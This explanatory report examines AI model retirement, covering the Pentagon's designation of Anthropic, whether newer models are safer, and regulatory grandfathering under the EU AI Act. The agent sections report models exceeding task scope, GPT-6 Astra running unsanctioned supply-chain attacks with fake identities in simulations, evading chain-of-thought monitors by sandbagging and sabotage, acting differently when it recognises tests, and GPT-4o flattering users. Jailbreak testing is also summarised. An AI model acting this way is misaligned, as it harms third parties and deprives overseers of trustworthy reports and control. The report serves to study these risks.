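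### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The largest known removal of AI from US government systems had little to do with any of these rules. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

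Anthropic's reasons were partly about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake might be grave. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions.

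Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, though departments that depended on them, such as the Pentagon, had up to six months. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws. By then GSA had suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and within a week the Treasury no longer had access to them. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove them.

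The government had serious reasons for wanting a different supplier. Armed forces need to know that a tool will work during an operation, and even Anthropic cannot predict everything Claude will do. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed that commanders call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

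Michael's written case for the designation relied heavily on the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence did not support that fear. By August the government had conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument against Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a new contract.

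The courts disagree about whether the designation was legal:

- On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the President's order, the contractor ban and the designation under one of the laws.
- On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case.
- On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.
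- On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation before it by two votes to one.

The Washington majority accepted that restrictions on a model could endanger military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model might shut down unexpectedly, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority also held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without meaning any harm. It considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that the government could now treat an openly stated contract term as a security threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to address deliberate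 subversion by deceptive means.

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, while the Washington ruling keeps it out of military contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

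Procurement was quick in this case but a poor way to identify unsafe systems. The government removed Anthropic's products because of the company's terms and, in Lin's view, its public criticism. Officials could have stopped buying them through ordinary procurement, without a special designation, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Unlike the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone, the February orders left the public free to use Claude, but they still affected private business. Before Lin intervened, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one of its partners had switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in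 2026 revenue, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

That strongly demonstrates how far a public buyer's influence can reach. But Anthropic had told a customer that its product was not ready for a particular use, which is the kind of warning a careful buyer should want. If companies expect to lose far more than the contract for giving such warnings, some will keep quiet.

The Pentagon's conditions could also spread. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its objections. A developer that wanted to offer everyone the same terms might drop its restrictions for private customers too, though it could easily write different terms for the military, as Anthropic did. Even so, procurement doesn't ensure that a large buyer will prefer the safer version.

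## Are newer AI systems safer than the ones they replace?

When an AI system is retired, whether by mandate or by the market, most of its users move to another one, usually newer. Market displacement therefore improves safety only if the newer system is safer. A mandate can do some good even without a replacement. A ban on making fake nude images, for example, works if people stop making them. But if a mandate removes a chatbot that people use to write reports, they will switch to another chatbot, and the mandate helps only if that one is safer.

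Tests from 2025 and 2026 do not show that newer models are reliably safer or reliably more dangerous than the ones they replace. The newest models from the more careful developers are generally harder to misuse and make fewer factual errors, with some clear exceptions, but they could do much more damage if something went wrong. If newer models were reliably safer, waiting for them to replace old ones would achieve much of what regulators want, and mandates would mainly speed this up. Hurrying people off old models would do harm if the new ones were reliably more dangerous.

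### What "safer" can mean

A model's safety depends on how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to misuse it, how reliably it behaves in ordinary use, and how much damage it could do if both failed. A new version can improve on the first two and be worse on the last. For misuse, a simple formula shows how the parts combine:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × damage from each success

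A new model with better safeguards can still cause more harm than the one it replaces. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to misuse an old model, 10% succeed, and each success causes $1,000 of damage. The expected harm is $100,000. If only 1% of attempts succeed with the new model, but it is so much more capable at hacking that each success causes $20,000 of damage, the expected harm doubles to $200,000.

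Developers mostly publish the success rate. The damage from each success is much harder to estimate, and it rises with the abilities that customers pay for.

### Safeguards against misuse

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since 2023. Its staff look for "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that experts needed about 40 times as long to break the later of two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a gain of this size as going from roughly ten minutes to roughly seven hours.

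That is a large improvement in half a year, but AISI measured it in only one pair of models and only for biological misuse, where developers have concentrated their efforts. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Davies, who works at AISI, contrasts about five hours of jailbreaking work for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. The time to a first jailbreak also overstates the protection if the person who finds it shares it with others.

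Davies attributes the gains to developers' work on safeguards, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks across the models compared. A newer model from a developer that has done little of this work may therefore be no harder to misuse than an old one.

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from AI models, and found large differences between models on sale at the same time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most customers who leave an old model go to a rival company, so someone who replaces a well-protected model with a newer one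 could end up with weaker safeguards.

Safeguards can also weaken between versions from the same developer. Commercial models often combine training to refuse dangerous requests with separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. With the filters off, an early build rarely refused one set of requests related to biological misuse, unlike its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says OpenAI then supplied a build that refused every request in the set. Builds with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so the public would have had some protection anyway. But customers could not have discovered the weakness from outside, because the filters would have hidden it.

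### Facts, health and self-harm

Most people never try to jailbreak a chatbot, and for them safety mainly means accurate answers and sensible treatment when they are vulnerable. Scores for different versions are often hard to compare because developers keep changing their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the versions released in ChatGPT that August, warns against comparing its figures with those in earlier reports, but it includes results for several versions on the same tests.

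The gains in accuracy are large. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult questions, including one on medicine, law and finance. On a test of clinical work, scores rose from 32.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 54.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Accuracy has not improved with every release. Lyons mentions studies suggesting that newer models invent facts more often. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false information 33% of the time on a test of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, so it got more right as well as more wrong.

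Some results for sensitive conversations improved and others got worse. The table gives the percentage of replies that stayed within OpenAI's rules. OpenAI chose hard cases and switched off its outer safeguards, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures.

| Subject of the test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
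| Emotional reliance, in long simulated conversations | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 90.1% | 91.3% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 82.7% | 76.5% |

The failure rate on self-harm tripled from 3.3% for the June update to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that this increase was statistically significant, as were the increases for sexual content and gore. It released the model anyway, noting that a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and said it would keep monitoring.

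Whether GPT-5.6 Sol is safer on self-harm depends on which version it replaces. It did worse than the version users had the day before, but failed about half as often as GPT-5.3 Instant. Someone moving from a model several versions old will usually benefit from more improvements than someone moving from the latest one. The table also shows large changes between updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept its name throughout, so users can't learn much about these risks from a model's name or original release date.

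### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI made GPT-4o worse when it updated the model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users soon posted examples of it praising obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The company later explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People often like replies that agree with them, so this probably weakened the other rewards that had limited flattery.

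OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the tests used to decide on release did not include a specific one for flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the test results and user feedback, and later called that the wrong decision.

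This counts against the view that users will move to safer models on their own, because their approval helped to produce and release the less safe one. OpenAI could correct its mistake within days because it still had the earlier version ready to run. A rule requiring developers to shut down each version as soon as its successor appeared would remove that option. But the restored version was only the better of the two, and families later sued OpenAI over GPT-4o's sycophancy more generally.

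### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents act on computers as well as answer questions, so reliability also means staying within the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra was better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It was also less likely to lose data or make unauthorised purchases, and harder to hijack with instructions hidden in a web page.

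AISI got a different result later that month. It gave three OpenAI models simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether they would attack third-party software projects that were not part of the task. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer tests. In a typical run, Astra created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code to a project's human reviewers.

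All the attacks took place in a simulation, and the testers had turned off the filters that should block such behaviour in public use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that they did this to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 once AISI's instructions stated plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

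A similar test by OpenAI had the opposite result. It gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two tests used different scenarios, and a model may act differently if it recognises a test. AISI thinks this may explain some of Astra's attacks, since a model that realises it is in a simulation might treat an attack as harmless. In another test, a model that recognises the test might behave better than it would in real work. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some of Astra's apparent improvements could be warning signs.

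Newer models may also be getting harder to check. Developers look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI saw this mainly when testers asked for it. Even so, a low count of observed misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it would be for Sol.

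Nobody can yet say with confidence whether GPT-6 Astra is a safer agent than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company choosing between them could rely more on limiting what the agent can access, which protects the company whichever test proves more accurate.

### How much damage a newer model could do

Newer models could clearly do more damage than older ones. Leading models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. Success on its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although AISI had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted. In another AISI study, people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a sensitive laboratory procedure if they used leading models as well as the internet.

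The increase has continued in 2026. OpenAI rates its models by the severe harm they could enable, with "Critical" above "High". In August it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity. In September GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is also Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model is also rated High for AI self-improvement, a level GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach.

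Outside tests point in the same direction. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, again with their safeguards disabled, found a way into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness and solved the exercise.

These abilities are also useful for defense. Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own software. A newer model might therefore reduce the total damage from cyberattacks even if criminals sometimes get past its safeguards. But that depends on defenders getting access first and fixing the flaws they find, and testing the model can't show whether they will.

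Keeping an old model in service does not make the new one less available to attackers. They are limited by the most capable model they can misuse, so retiring a weaker one makes little difference. An organisation choosing its own agent, however, decides which model gets access to its files and accounts.

### Releases withheld in autumn 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

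*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had shelved the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) explains that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to go beyond what a task allowed. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model to build later versions of GPT-6. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

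Google held back Gemini 4 Argon two days after OpenAI's announcement, but for a different reason. It was worried about what hackers could do with the model, so it gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The restriction was short, and on 13 October Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses and consumers could use the model.

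Both companies acted without an order, as Anthropic had when it held back Mythos. But OpenAI's decision also shows that a developer's next model can be less safe than its current one. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, many users would have moved to it within weeks, and this ordinary replacement would have made them less safe. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not be the one to make it, because some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic.

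Some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that later models will be safe enough to release. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for a November report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

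OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models, so the account is better evidence of serious internal disagreement than of how dangerous the models are. If the companies keep their best models private, old ones will probably stay in use longer.

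### When the replacement is harmful too

Regulators of chemicals have often run into regrettable substitution, in which a harmful chemical is replaced by another that is also harmful. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many CFCs don't damage the ozone layer because they contain no chlorine, but over a century a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The problem grew with demand for cooling, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs as well.

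Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a in fridges and car air conditioners was still an improvement, because CFC-12 warms the climate about 11,000 times as much as carbon dioxide and also damages the ozone layer. HFCs were safer than the chemicals they replaced, but not safe enough to use in growing amounts for decades.

Replacing bisphenol A (BPA) brought less benefit. Manufacturers used BPA in plastic bottles, can linings and till receipts until evidence that it mimics the hormone oestrogen turned customers and regulators against it. Many receipt makers switched to bisphenol S, a similar chemical, and could truthfully call their paper "BPA-free". In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed the research and found that bisphenol S was about as hormonally active as BPA. The European Chemicals Agency added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern in 2023.

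Bisphenol S was an easy substitute for BPA because their structures are so similar, but that similarity also made it likely to have the same effects on the body. The same problem arises when replacing AI models. The easiest replacement for a chatbot is another one trained in much the same way, perhaps built on the same underlying model. A model that is good at helping owners find flaws in their software will also be good at helping attackers find them.

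### Checking the substitute first

To avoid this mistake, a regulator would have to find out which models users are likely to switch to. Some may move to the developer's own successor, but rivals take most of an old model's business, so the regulator would need to test several companies' models and the popular open-weight ones. It would also have to retest the old model, because scores from an earlier version of a test may not be comparable, so developers would need to keep retired versions available to testers.

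The tests should match how the model will be used. A model that replaces a companion chatbot should be tested in long simulated conversations about self-harm and dependence, and one that replaces a coding agent should be tested on tasks that could lead it to exceed its instructions. Testers would have to examine both the complete product and the model without its outer filters, since SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra only with the filters off. They should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is hard to misuse but will soon lose its users to one that doesn't.

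Some shared tests already exist. On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a safety index covering 56 models, which combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves subjects such as flattery, deception and privacy for later, so the index would not have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Developers' own assessments cover more subjects, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes manipulation, loss of control and cheating on tasks. But each company chooses its own tests, so models from different companies are hard to compare.

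Such checks need not take long. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. This evaluation covered one kind of risk in one model, with the developer's cooperation. Checking half a dozen likely substitutes for several risks would take more staff, but testers could do much of the work before anyone proposed withdrawing the old model.

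### Where age is a fair guide

A newer model is usually the safer choice for factual questions, especially in medicine, law and finance, if both models are general-purpose, come from the same developer and are several versions apart. A clinic that still answers patients' questions with GPT-5.3 Instant would probably do better with GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may also be safer as assistants that read emails and web pages, because they seem harder to hijack, though most of that evidence comes from developers.

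How well a system resists deliberate misuse depends more on its developer than on its release date. The models FAR.AI found easiest and hardest to break were all current, so a rule that retired everything over eighteen months old would have left the weak ones on sale. Age is also a poor guide to the safety of chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, because results on self-harm and flattery have gone up and down from one update to the next. For agents with access to important systems, test results conflict and the possible damage is rising, so an older, less capable agent may be safer.

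Newer open-weight models may well be more dangerous than the ones they replace. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's outer filters, and Davies reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. With so little protection, the harm a model can do depends largely on its capability, which improves more reliably than anything else with each release.

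## Which old systems stay in use

A rule that makes new AI systems safer does not protect people who keep using an old one, and it can give more of them a reason not to switch. Old systems often stay in use despite new rules and competitors because lawmakers exempt them or because people have copies that nobody else can switch off.

### Why new rules spare old equipment

Many American laws are stricter for new equipment than for old. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) lists examples from laws on air and water pollution, hazardous waste, workplace safety, cars and buildings. Lawmakers have respectable reasons for this. Pollution controls usually cost less to build into a new plant than to add to an old one, at least in the short term, and it seems unfair to change the rules for someone who has already built.

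Politics also helps keep old systems in use. Owners of existing equipment know what a rule would cost them and can organise against it. California's car owners did so in the 1960s, when they defeated a requirement to fit pollution controls to cars they already had. Nobody can organise the people who will buy cars in ten years' time. Stavins adds that established firms may welcome strict rules for new plants, because such rules make it more expensive to compete with them.

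Most AI developers would gain less from such an exemption than a power company does. They replace their models so often that the strict rule would soon apply to them too. A company that sells one specialised product for many years, such as a program that ranks job applicants, would gain more.

### How a rule for new cars keeps old ones running

In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht showed that strict standards for new cars could temporarily increase pollution. His argument starts with an owner deciding whether to repair a broken car. Repair makes sense if it costs less than the difference between the car's value in working order and its value as scrap.

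Suppose a broken car would be worth $1,000 if repaired and $200 as scrap, and the repair costs $900. The repair adds only $800 of value, so the owner scraps the car. Then a new pollution standard raises the price of new cars. Some buyers choose used cars instead, which raises the old car's repaired value to $1,200. The same repair now adds $1,000, so the owner pays for it and keeps driving a car that pollutes more than a new one.

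Gruenspecht estimated the size of this effect for the American limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides that applied to new cars from 1981. Sales of new cars were 2% to 5% lower over the first five years. For the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxides fell from the start. The other two pollutants fell as old cars wore out, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5% and hydrocarbons were 15% below the levels expected without the limits. Gruenspecht also estimated that paying owners $250 to scrap a fifteen-year-old car would have produced cleaner air than either the limits or no limits.

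Car owners respond to such incentives. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* estimates that a $1 change in the petrol price alters the number of efficient cars scrapped, relative to inefficient ones, by 18%.

In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues studied half a century of American pollution tests. Air pollution per mile from new cars has fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967, and the standards caused at least half of that fall. But most of the pollution in any year comes from cars more than 10 to 15 years old, which are largely exempt from the standards. American registration fees make this worse because they are higher for newer, cleaner cars.

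Jacobsen and colleagues then modelled an annual fee based on the damage done by each type and age of car. The fee would bring gains of about $300 billion, mainly because owners would scrap old cars sooner. The same kind of fee on new cars alone would leave society worse off, because people would keep their old cars longer.

Exempting old cars mostly meant that the standards achieved less than they could have, but they were still worthwhile. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the benefits of the standards introduced in the 2000s were 10 to 15 times their cost.

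### The power plants that stayed open

Old cars eventually rust, but owners can keep a power plant running for decades. Since the 1970s, the American New Source Review programme has required new plants to match the best available pollution controls. It exempts existing plants unless their owners make a major modification that increases emissions. Its supporters expected cleaner plants to replace the old ones.

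Many owners kept the old plants instead. Stavins cites a study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that environmental regulation increased the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. They mostly did not find that older plants polluted significantly more, perhaps because new plants of that period were no more efficient. Maloney and Brady, using different data, concluded that the delay did harm the environment. The evidence that the rules delayed retirement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increased pollution.

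The rules also affected which plants companies used. Under a 1977 law, new coal plants had to run scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Scrubbers were so expensive to run that some companies used their older plants at full capacity and cut output from the new ones. A business could similarly send most of its work to an older AI model if safeguards made the newer one slower or more expensive.

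Owners who wanted to improve an old plant risked losing its exemption. Suppose an upgrade lets a plant produce more electricity from each ton of coal. The company will probably run it more, so the plant's emissions may rise even if regional pollution falls. The upgrade could then count as a major modification and force the company to meet the standards for a new plant. In 1999 the government began legal action against several companies, alleging that they had passed off major upgrades as routine maintenance.

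### A hundred users of an AI model

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose 100 people use either an old model, which causes 10 units of expected harm per user each year, or a new one, which causes 4. Twenty of them use the old model. A strict rule for new models then cuts their harm to 2 units per user, but it also makes them more expensive or more likely to refuse harmless requests, so 50 people stay with the old model. Total expected harm rises from 520 units a year to 600.

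| Policy | Users of the old model | Users of the new model | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 80 | 20 × 10 + 80 × 4 = 520 |
| Strict rule, old model exempt | 50 | 50 | 50 × 10 + 50 × 2 = 600 |
| Strict rule, no exemption | 0 | 100 | 100 × 2 = 200 |

With the exemption for old systems, the rule makes every new model safer but increases total harm. If the rule ends the exemption and everyone switches to a new model, total harm falls by more than 60%.

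Whether the strict rule reduces harm depends on how many people stay on the old model. If *n* people stay, total harm is 10*n* + 2(100 − *n*), or 200 + 8*n*. This equals the original 520 when *n* is 40, so the rule reduces harm if fewer than 40 people stay. An increase from 20 to 50 is a much bigger response than the 2% to 5% drop in sales that Gruenspecht estimated for cars. A real rule with an exemption would more likely reduce harm, but by less than the same rule without one. The example also assumes that the new model is safer.

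Stavins expects exemptions to do the most damage where products last a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. Hosted models don't last long, but an exempt system that runs on its owner's machines could stay in use for as long as the owner wants.

### What the EU's AI Act exempts

Article 111 of the AI Act covers systems and models that reached the market before the relevant rules applied. The EU amended it in July 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text.

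| Already on the market | Before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, which must mark their output as AI-made | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI in certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date the high-risk rules apply | 2 August 2030 |
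| Other high-risk systems | The date the high-risk rules apply | No date, unless the design changes significantly |

Under the most generous exemption, shown in the last row, a private company that already has a high-risk system on the market may never have to bring it up to the new standard. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, where a bad decision can do serious harm.

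The 2026 amendment made this exemption available to more systems by delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The exemption depends on the same dates, so companies gained another 16 or 24 months to release a system that qualifies. A program for ranking job applicants will be exempt if it first goes on sale in November 2027, but not if it first goes on sale in January 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

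The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to the amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026), a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards "without any additional obligations". An employer could therefore buy the November 2027 program for the first time in 2035. American car standards, by contrast, applied to every new car, including those of an old design.

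A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and the company must then comply in full, which includes a formal assessment of the system. This creates the same problem as New Source Review. A company that finds a serious weakness in an exempt system may prefer a small repair to a redesign that would make it safer. The EU's new liability rules on missing safety updates create an opposing incentive. It is too early to know which incentive will be stronger, since the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

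Market displacement may end some of these exemptions. If the program for ranking applicants uses a hosted model, the model's developer will probably shut that model down within a couple of years, and the company will have to switch to another. The switch could well count as a significant change, although Article 111 does not define the term. A program that runs on an open-weight model, or on the company's own, can stay the same indefinitely.

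The exemption for general-purpose models matters less. GPT-4o is scheduled to shut down seven months before it would have to comply, and most other hosted models of its age will probably be gone by then too. Developers of old open-weight models must also comply by August 2027, but they can't change the copies that other people have.

None of these exemptions applies to the practices that the Act bans outright. The ban on AI systems that make fake nude images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 for both old and new systems. Cuatrecasas explains that the ban covers developers whose systems are meant to make such images, and developers whose systems could foreseeably be used to make them and lack reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system for that purpose. Lawmakers worried about a particular practice can therefore avoid grandfathering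 by banning it for old and new systems.

Legislators could set an end date for all other systems, as the EU did for those used by public authorities. Cato Institute's *Air Pollution Regulation Grandfathering* warns that legislators will be tempted to extend such a date in return for political support. The EU has already postponed its high-risk rules once.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An open-weight model can stay in use without any exemption. Users can run a downloaded copy on their own computers without contacting the developer, so nobody can switch it off remotely. The copy will work for as long as somebody has a machine that can run it.

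The developer can't repair those copies either. When a company improves the safeguards on a hosted model, every user gets the new version at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. Users can run an open-weight model without the developer's safety filters, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they can also remove safeguards from the model itself by training it further.

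It is hard to measure how many people still use old open-weight models. The best records come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Models from before 2023 had a surprisingly large share of downloads, which the paper attributes to outdated software that keeps fetching old models automatically. For example, one popular program downloads an old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code, although hardly anybody uses the model.

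To avoid counting such downloads, Longpre and colleagues mostly counted only those from a model's first year. That is sensible for measuring popularity, but it leaves out people who keep using a model for longer. It also misses anyone who downloaded a model once, years ago, and still runs it every day.

Some old models may well stay in use. Many people have modest computers, and the median model downloaded in 2025 was only slightly larger than in 2023, even though the average size grew about 25-fold. OpenRouter customers were slow to replace the old models they used for role-play and translation, and people who run a model at home can keep using it after its developer retires it.

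### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

People kept downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image generator, after it was removed from its official page. The American company Runway created the model with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in the enormous image collection used to train it. Criminals were also using the model to make new abuse images.

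At the end of August 2024, the model disappeared from Runway's page on Hugging Face. It had been the most popular image generator on the site, with more than 6 million downloads in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). AI safety experts writing for the magazine had just asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model. Hugging Face told them that it had not taken the model down. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it and described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models the company no longer maintained.

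The model was still available on Civitai, another site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Other people re-uploaded it to Hugging Face. These copies counted as new models, so they appear in the first-year figures from Longpre and colleagues. Among all models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked second, with 2.4% of downloads, and another ranked fifth, with 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than the top-ranked model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%.

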